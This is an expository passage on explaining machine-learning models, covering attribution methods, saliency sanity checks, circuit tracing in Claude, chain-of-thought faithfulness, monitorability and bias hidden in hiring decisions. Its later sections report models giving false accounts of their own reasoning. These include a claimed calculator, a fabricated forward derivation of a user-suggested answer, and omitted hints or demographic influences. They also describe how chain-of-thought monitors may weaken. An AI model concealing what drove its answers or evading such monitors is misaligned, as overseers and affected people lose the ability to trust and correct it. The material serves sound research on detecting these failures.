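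The slopes have not changed, because they measure the effect of very small changes, and the rule still applies to an applicant whose income rises from 30 to 31. The counterfactuals for utilisation and income are also the same, because each change is large enough that the rule no longer applies. A longer history does not stop the rule from applying, so the history needed rises from 11 years to 17.

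Each method has described both models correctly, but an applicant could still draw false conclusions from any of them. Someone who knows only the slopes would divide the missing 130 points by 4 and aim for an income of 62.5, when 47.5 is enough. Someone who reads that income contributed −70 might expect to gain 70 points by reaching the average income, but would actually gain 100 because the penalty also disappears. Someone who gets only the utilisation counterfactual can't tell that the lender has a special rule for people like them.

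LIME can give either kind of answer, depending on how widely it samples. If it compares incomes of 28, 30 and 32 thousand, with the other features fixed, it finds a slope of 4 points per thousand. If it compares 20, 30 and 40 thousand, the scores are 180, 220 and 320, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 7. Both slopes are correct, because the 4 applies to a small pay rise and the 7 is an average over a range that includes the rule's threshold.

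Zhong notes that explanation methods draw on different evidence and are used to answer different questions. Slopes show how a small increase in an input would change the model's output, and Shapley values divide the gap between two people's results among the inputs. A counterfactual gives a change that would have been enough to alter the decision. The refused applicant probably wants a counterfactual, while a developer checking whether the extra rule is working would do better with Shapley values.

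### Saliency maps and random weights

For images, attributions are usually shown as a saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Variants multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, average the maps of several noisy copies of the picture (SmoothGrad), or add up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one (Integrated Gradients). Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the score back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive outlines. Grad-CAM uses one of the network's last layers to mark larger patches of the picture.

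Saliency maps with sharp outlines are easy to believe. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether those outlines depend on the network at all. They replaced the learned weights of networks trained to recognise objects, digits and clothes with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that is supposed to show what the network learned should degrade.

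The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised parts of the network, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, hardly changed however much was randomised. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the plus and minus signs lost all connection with the original almost at once, but the outline of the bird in one test picture stayed visible through several rounds of randomisation. A person could easily have taken that map for a good explanation.

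In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The researchers compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network or training data, and whose output looks very similar to theirs.

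*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argued in 2021 that the result of a sanity check depends on the task. If a picture contains a single object, a correct map of the trained network and a meaningless map of the random one may both show that object. The paper therefore combined several objects in one picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the object that decided the label. So its original failure doesn't prove that the method is useless, but it does show that a convincing map of a single object is poor evidence that it is true to the model.

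Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image network and reported that the maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized. Passing the check shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the map could still point to the wrong pixels.

### Practitioners with conflicting explanations

Data scientists who explain models often see two methods contradict each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. In an example from one of them, a past bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

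The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients. On a network trained on COMPAS data about defendants, ten of the 15 pairs ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, where both worked with the same large patches. The rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which work with single pixels, had practically no correlation (0.001).

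Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. In tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The credit formula shows the same pattern. Ranked by the size of the slopes (4, −3, 10), history comes first and utilisation last. Multiplying each slope by the applicant's value gives 120, −180 and 40, which exactly reverses the order. Both calculations are correct, but readers may see a contradiction if a table lists both under "feature importance".

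Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it, and gradient times input in 7% of those that included it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third amounted to saying that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours explanations that seem plausible, and one that exposes a fault in the model is likely to seem wrong.

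Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 people who said they had met such disagreements in their own work, 12 (86%) either used an arbitrary personal rule of thumb (seven people) or had no way of resolving them (five). The other two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

One response has been to change how models are trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a network's training objective, so that developers can decide how much disagreement to accept. This may well reduce confusion for users. But explanations can agree without being faithful to the model, as the close match between the outputs of Guided Backpropagation and the edge detector shows.

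### What an attribution cannot tell its reader

A Shapley value need not match the effect of any change the applicant could make, as with the −70 for income in the second model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is much more fundamental. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

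The reader of an attribution wants to know how the model behaves near the applicant, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside this neighbourhood, and that the model comes from a class flexible enough to behave one way inside it and vary freely outside it. Neural networks are normally flexible enough. Under these assumptions, any rule for interpreting the attribution that recognises every rising score with probability p will also mistake some falling score for a rising one with probability p or more, which is no better than random guessing.

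The proof works by constructing models, which the credit formula can illustrate. We can replace its four points per thousand of income with a curve that is worth 140 points at an income of 25, falls steadily to 100 at 35, and then climbs to 160 at 40, leaving the rest of the formula unchanged. An income of 30 is still worth 120 points, so the applicant still scores 280 and the average applicant 400. The Shapley values are still −40, −60 and −20, so they can't distinguish the two models, even though raising the applicant's income from 30 to 32 now lowers the score by 8 points instead of raising it by 8.

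A network fitted to patchy records might contain such a curve, so Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether ordinary training avoids the problem. They used five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and compared the attributions for 20 examples with the effect of actually changing a feature. The results for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because networks trained on such data can be fairly simple. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

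Despite the theorem, attributions give the right answer for a linear model, and gradients are reliable for very small changes. An attribution also still divides the gap correctly. Anyone who can run the model can test a change directly. With the curve above, 41 runs with incomes from 20 to 60 would reveal the dip. For a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out, with over 90% reliability, whether it responds to small changes in ten features. A lender can easily do that many runs on its own computer, but an applicant who gets one letter cannot.

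Later papers have sometimes overstated what the theorem proves. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Shapley values have both properties.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that single-feature attributions fail even for very simple functions if some of the features are correlated. It proposes giving numbers to groups of features instead. For the lender's second model, such an explanation might look like this: income −40, utilisation −60, history −20, and low income together with high utilisation −60. This adds up to the same 180 points as the Shapley values, but also shows the extra rule. With many features, there are too many possible groups to list, so the method has to choose which ones to show.

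### When retraining changes the main reason

Lenders retrain their models, and Caraker and colleagues show that attributions can then change even if the data and the method stay the same. They prove a theorem about ranking features by overall importance, which they checked with the proof software Lean. If two features are closely correlated, their order of importance can differ between equally good models. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable from one training run to the next, and complete, meaning that it always places one feature above the other.

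Two rules sort the four past borrowers from the previous section perfectly, one using only income and the other only utilisation. A faithful explanation of either rule attributes the decision entirely to the feature that rule uses, so the explanation the lender reports depends on which rule training happened to produce. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68%. They describe a credit model in which income and the debt-to-income ratio swap places as the top feature in about half of the retraining runs, even though only the initial random numbers differ.

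Their solution is to train at least 25 models and average the attributions, which brings the rate of reversals below 1%. Features that are interchangeable in the data then come out tied. A tie is the accurate result for a developer who wants to know what the data can support. It is less useful to the refused applicant, because the lender made the decision with one model, which may have used only one of the two features.

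## Explaining neural networks and language models from the inside

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can show that income affected a result but not how the network used it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the steps between input and output. Most of the work below concerns language models, which users can also ask how they reached an answer. Asking takes much less work, but the model's explanation can differ from what researchers find inside the network, even for a sum as simple as 36 + 59.

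### Finding internal features

Anthropic's developers do not understand how their models do most things, according to the company's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Looking at single units doesn't help much, because a typical unit in a language model responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so training spreads each concept over many units.

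Suppose a tiny network that reads letters from loan applicants has two units and represents three topics:

| Topic of the letter | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Late rent | 1 | 0 |
| New job | 0 | 1 |
| Divorce | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 is active for both late rent and divorce, so its activity alone has no clear meaning. The pattern across both units has a clear meaning as long as few letters mention both late rent and a new job, because those letters would produce the same pattern as letters about a divorce. Such patterns are the network's internal features.

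To find them in a real model, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's units. The training makes this quantity as small as possible:

reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because of the penalty, only about a hundred features are active at each word or part of a word, although the largest transcoder has 30 million. Nobody specifies in advance what the features mean, so a researcher reads passages in which a feature is active and gives it a label such as "Texas".

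### From features to circuits

To trace a circuit, here a group of connected features, Ameisen and colleagues put the transcoder in place of the model's own units, which gives them a "replacement model" built from features. For a single prompt, they also hold fixed the model's attention, the part that determines which earlier words it draws on. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

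effect of feature A on feature B = activity of A × weight from A to B

A feature becomes active if the effects arriving at it add up to more than a threshold, rather like the lender's credit formula with its cutoff of 350. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these effects, from the words of the prompt to the output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. It also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

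Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it against the original model by changing features there. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it produce words that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". These interventions test for causes inside the model in the way described earlier, by changing one thing to see whether another changes.

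### How Claude adds 36 and 59

To study arithmetic, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because it is active for both 40 + 52 and 70 + 22. A feature for a second number ending in 9 appears as ten parallel stripes.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths that run in parallel:

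- **Approximate:** features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Exact:** features for a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Both paths influence the output. The exact path works like looking up an entry in a memorised addition table, and the approximate path supplies the tens digit. The only number between 87 and 97 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. This account includes no step for carrying a 1.

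The researchers also asked the model for the sum in one word, and then how it had worked it out. Its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced how the model produced the answer 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its own method of adding came from adjustments that improved its predictions, and nothing forced the explanation to match the method. The schoolbook method does give 95, so the reply would count as a justification in the ISO/IEC draft's sense, but it appears to be false as an account of how the model found the answer.

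The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts without a plus sign. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This test could have shown that the label "6 + 9" was wrong, so the result is good evidence that the label is roughly right.

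### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is difficult to quantify. The cases they present are the successes, and even in those they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The replacement model does not closely copy the original. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest transcoder version gave the same most likely next word as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it. For any single prompt, they can add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. Two models can also produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, as the lookup table and the credit formula showed.

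The graphs also leave out attention, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why. They show only active features, so they cannot explain why a feature stayed inactive. If a lender used a language model to read bank statements, a refused applicant might ask why five years of rent paid on time had not counted in their favor, and the graph would not contain the answer.

In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raised a more serious criticism. In a toy model with a known circuit, transcoders represented a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step paths. Their outputs still matched the model's, and the penalty for active features encouraged this change. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where two kinds of transcoder sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

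If something similar happened with 36 + 59, the graph could be missing an intermediate step. The experiment with the journal reference is evidence that the 6 + 9 feature exists, but it can't rule out other contributions. The evidence that Claude uses the two paths is therefore stronger than the evidence that it never carries a 1.

Other groups have taken up the method anyway. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring internal features, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. A public program, *circuit-tracer*, draws the graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users set features to any value to see how the output changes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that process both images and text. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* applies it to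 a protein model and recovers 82–89% of the original model's performance. That is much closer than 50%, but the tasks differ, so the figures don't show that the method has improved.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more plausibly an explanation than the reply about carrying the 1, because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. It can still omit or misstate what determined the answer.

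Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64 and computed the square root of 64, as its text indicated. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph of the model's computation showed no sign of a calculation, although one could have taken place outside the graph.

In the third example, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, but this time the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model worked backward, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, but its written reasoning presented 0.8 as the cosine and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. In the square root example, a suggested answer did not change the result.

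Tracing is too laborious for thousands of answers, so larger tests plant a known influence and check whether the text mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes how to plant one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option, chosen at random.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's option.

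The usual next step is to look for the professor in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used misleading hints on 12 reasoning models with public weights and found 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The models acknowledged it as follows:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.3% |
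| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone who reads only the final answers would miss the hint in about 67% of these cases, compared with about 12% for someone who reads the reasoning. Reading the reasoning is therefore valuable, but a hint may have had an effect even if the reasoning does not mention it. The rates varied widely between models and types of hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues against treating every omission as unfaithfulness. Its full title states that a chain of thought "can be faithful without hint verbalization", and it warns that checking for particular words can be misleading. This is fair, since every explanation leaves something out, and a text can accurately describe some steps without mentioning what prompted them. But an auditor checking for discrimination needs to know whether one particular factor influenced the decision,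 and a chain of thought that is faithful in this sense may still omit it.

Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier studies that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a mistake, the model probably did not rely on that step. The paper also cites a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, though that study tested only one kind of hint.

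A model's written reasoning can omit a major influence on its answer even when the problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes a difficult medical diagnosis task in which the patient's sex strongly influenced the answers, but the reasoning almost never acknowledged it. This influence is not necessarily a bias, because sex can be a legitimate clue to a diagnosis, but a doctor who relied on the written reasoning would not know how strong it was.

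### Whether written reasoning is becoming less useful

Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended investing in this monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as models change. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning revealed, which would make it harder for them to deliberately hide something.

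By the end of the year, the outlook for monitoring models through their written reasoning was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write when they do reason in writing. Base models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over its written reasoning, and so can training on other models' text. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable.

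The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests new models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models to write reasoning that better predicts their behaviour, and linked the gains to improvements in faithfulness. It did not establish how well the gains would last under further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. Results from one generation of models are a poor guide to the next, so the 12% above is not a general error rate for reading a model's reasoning.

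### Hiring decisions with a missing reason

The omissions matter more when the hidden influence is a person's race or sex. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which job candidates to interview. One set of tests used 111 real information technology CVs, with names changed to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. The prompts told the models not to discriminate.

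In simple tests, the instructions worked and the groups had almost equal interview rates. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. For the model Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Any bias favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. With Meta's culture description, this remained true even after the researchers removed all the language about diversity.

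Keyword searches and a review by another language model found no mention of race or gender in the written justifications. The researchers also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them. These texts would have given an employer no reason to suspect a bias, but changing the names on the CVs revealed it without access to the model's internals.

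Knowledge of the internals was useful for reducing the bias. The researchers ran each model on artificial examples that differed by race or gender and averaged its internal activity for each group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction in the model's activity that stands for race or gender. They then moved every candidate to the midpoint along that direction:

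v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is the model's internal activity, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v · u is the candidate's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages are 2 and 6, b is 4. A candidate at 5.5 moves down 1.5 and one at 2.5 moves up 1.5, so both end up at 4. The rest of the activity stays the same. The researchers made this change at every word and in every layer.

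The researchers edited four models with public weights, and the remaining gap was typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. Because the researchers had found the direction using names in a separate dataset, this result suggests that the direction represents race more broadly.

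The edit reduced some models' general performance more than others'. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost only 0.1 percentage points, but Gemma-3 12B fell from 73.2% to 69.5%. The study covers two racial groups and two genders, and its scenarios mostly lack detailed job descriptions. Employers that can reach a model only through an online service cannot make the edit themselves. The edit reduces the effect of race on average, but a rejected candidate cannot learn from it what else counted against them.

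### Whether a circuit is an explanation in human terms

Few employers or job candidates could understand the circuit behind a hiring decision, even if researchers traced it. An attribution graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections after researchers remove the less important parts. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this pruning typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten but loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Researchers then group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram. Lindsey and colleagues describe the published diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

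One can argue that such a graph does not explain the model in human terms, because a layperson can understand only the specialist's summary of it and cannot check that summary. On this view, laypeople who rely on tracing must trust the people who study the model instead of the model itself.

On the other hand, people accept explanations of this kind in other fields. A doctor can explain an illness to a patient who would learn nothing from the laboratory results. Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology, where scientists also study complicated systems that nobody designed in detail. And if understanding depends on the audience, as Fleisher argues, a graph that a specialist can follow is an explanation for that specialist. It can also be turned into an explanation for other people. To add 36 and 59, for example, the model estimates the size of the sum and separately works out its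 last digit. A child who can add would understand that explanation, and a specialist can test it by changing the features.

The second view seems right for the addition example, because the features there match ideas people already have, such as "ends in 5". Features in other networks may not. A lender's network might use a feature that combines spending habits, addresses and phrasing in a way no existing word describes. Specialists could learn to predict what that feature does and still be unable to tell the applicant anything useful.

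Even when a model's computation can be translated into terms people understand, someone has to check the translation against the model, because an explanation that is easy to follow may not be accurate. For example, carrying the 1 is easier to follow than two parallel paths.

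## Using explanations to find faults in a model

Developers usually look for a model's mistakes by testing it on held-out cases, records they set aside before fitting it. The test shows how often the model is wrong on cases like those it learned from. But if the held-out cases share a fault with the training records, the model can score well because of that fault, and an explanation may be the only warning.

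### Faults that a test score can hide

Suppose the lender replaces its credit formula with a network fitted to past loans. Several things could go wrong:

| Fault | Example at the lender | Score on held-out records | What an explanation might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the data | Defaulters' records come from a debt collector that rounds incomes to whole thousands | Too high | Incomes of 30.0 and 30.1 get very different scores |
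| Leaking feature | The records count reminder letters, which the lender sends only after a missed payment | Too high | Reminder letters matter more than anything else |
| Wrong labels | A clerk recorded some repaid loans as defaults | Unreliable, since the held-out records contain the same errors | Perhaps nothing unusual |
| Wrong direction of effect | Borrowers with high utilisation defaulted less because the lender helped them with repayment plans | Normal | High utilisation adds points |
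| Fault after deployment | A new supplier reports utilisation as 0.6 instead of 60 | Normal, since the test came earlier | Utilisation hardly affects anyone's score |

The last column is useful only to someone who knows what to expect. For example, reminder letters look like a sensible predictor of default to someone who doesn't know that the lender sends them after a borrower has defaulted.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

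In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The AUC is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.

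A less accurate program that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference page from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

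The researchers could see from the rule what the program had learned, but they needed the doctors to explain why it was dangerous. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have withheld the care that made the rule true. Testing the program on held-out patients would not have revealed this, because they had received the same care and the rule would have predicted their survival correctly.

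The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They still decided against using the networks on patients, because they could not identify what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

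Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to 14,199 patients from the project. It was slightly more accurate than an ensemble of decision trees (AUC 0.857 versus 0.846), and one of its 56 curves and grids again showed asthma lowering the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective. The researchers suspected the same cause but wanted to investigate before removing either term. The heart rate curve was odd because the records gave 91% of patients a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or someone had assumed it was normal.

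Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good model for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict what happens to patients under the usual care, while a hospital has to decide who gets that care.

### Horse tags and X-ray markers

With images, the developer first has to work out what the highlighted pixels show. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers that did well on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. It used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output score back through the model to the pixels. In pictures of horses, the method highlighted the horse and rider for one classifier, a neural network, but for the other,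 an older type of classifier, it highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

The collection had been in use for years, but nobody had reported the tags. Anyone could see, without special expertise, that a classifier should not identify horses by a caption. To test whether the older classifier did so, the researchers cut out the tag, which greatly lowered that classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the network's. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

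The neural network also used a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they looked through its maps by hand. They found it with a program that groups maps with similar patterns. One group of aeroplane pictures had highlights along the borders, where software had added padding to make the pictures square. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and changing how the software added it strongly affected the network's output.

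Shortcuts can do more harm in medicine. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of model several teams had published for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the more than 112,000 negative ones came from one US hospital. Any visible difference between the two sources could therefore reveal the diagnosis, much like the debt collector's rounded incomes.

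The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Testing on new data revealed the problem, and explanations helped to find the cause. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the image edges and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. Radiologists don't use either to diagnose COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between positive and negative images, and the predicted odds of disease changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

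They also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. Their models used the patient's position, which differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data as well. Some of the models' performance on that data may therefore have had nothing to do with the lungs.

### Experiments with planted faults

Those cases show that explanations can reveal faults, but not how many faults they miss. Researchers can measure this by planting faults themselves. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. It classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly when shown them alone, so it had clearly learned to use the background. The attribution methods they tested highlighted the background.

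The same methods were much worse at exposing wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels on 10% of the training pictures and compared each picture's map with the one from a network trained on its correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. This is not surprising, since changing a picture's label doesn't change what the picture shows. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, may work better. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an experiment in which they helped to uncover swapped labels.

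Adebayo and colleagues also simulated a fault that appears after deployment, by giving networks a kind of picture they had not been trained on. The map for a piece of clothing could look much the same whether the network had been trained on clothes or on handwritten digits. A developer who checked only whether the maps looked reasonable could easily miss that the network was being used on the wrong kind of picture.

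In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling models that recognise dog breeds. They saw predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. They firmly rejected models trained on wrong labels, mostly because of the wrong predictions rather than the maps. Their verdict on the model with the background shortcut was less clear, with median ratings of 2 or 3. The researchers caution that most people can tell right answers from wrong ones with dogs, and may rely less on the predictions in tasks where they can't.

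In all these tests, the researchers knew which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when a developer doesn't know. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and to pictures of dogs. Attribution maps usually highlighted the tag if the picture contained one. The methods did poorly at detecting the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

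The maps also highlighted the tag for models that did not use it. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore still has to remove it and check whether the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse images.

If none of the pictures a developer inspects has a tag, the maps can't highlight one. The study concludes that the methods fail in this situation. However, for three of the four attribution methods, the faulty and sound models produced only weakly similar maps of untagged pictures (0.32 to 0.42), so the shortcut did have some effect. A developer who has only the faulty model can't make this comparison, and a difference between the maps wouldn't show that a tag caused it.

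The researchers then asked 200 people to rate models for deployment and warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
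| Effect of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who had not been warned were less enthusiastic about the faulty model after seeing explanations, but they did not reject it. The only group with a median below 3 had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as "hospital tag", affects the output. Because the user chooses the concept, TCAV is useful for confirming a suspicion about the tag only if someone already has one.

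*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on shortcuts that the user does not know about. Its subtitle makes the more optimistic claim that some explanations "may be effective". This does not necessarily contradict the user study, since an explanation can contain evidence that people overlook.

### Readable models and overlooked errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more errors when they can read the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the credit formula, with either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments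 and the same predictions, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though accepting the prediction would have given them better results on typical apartments.

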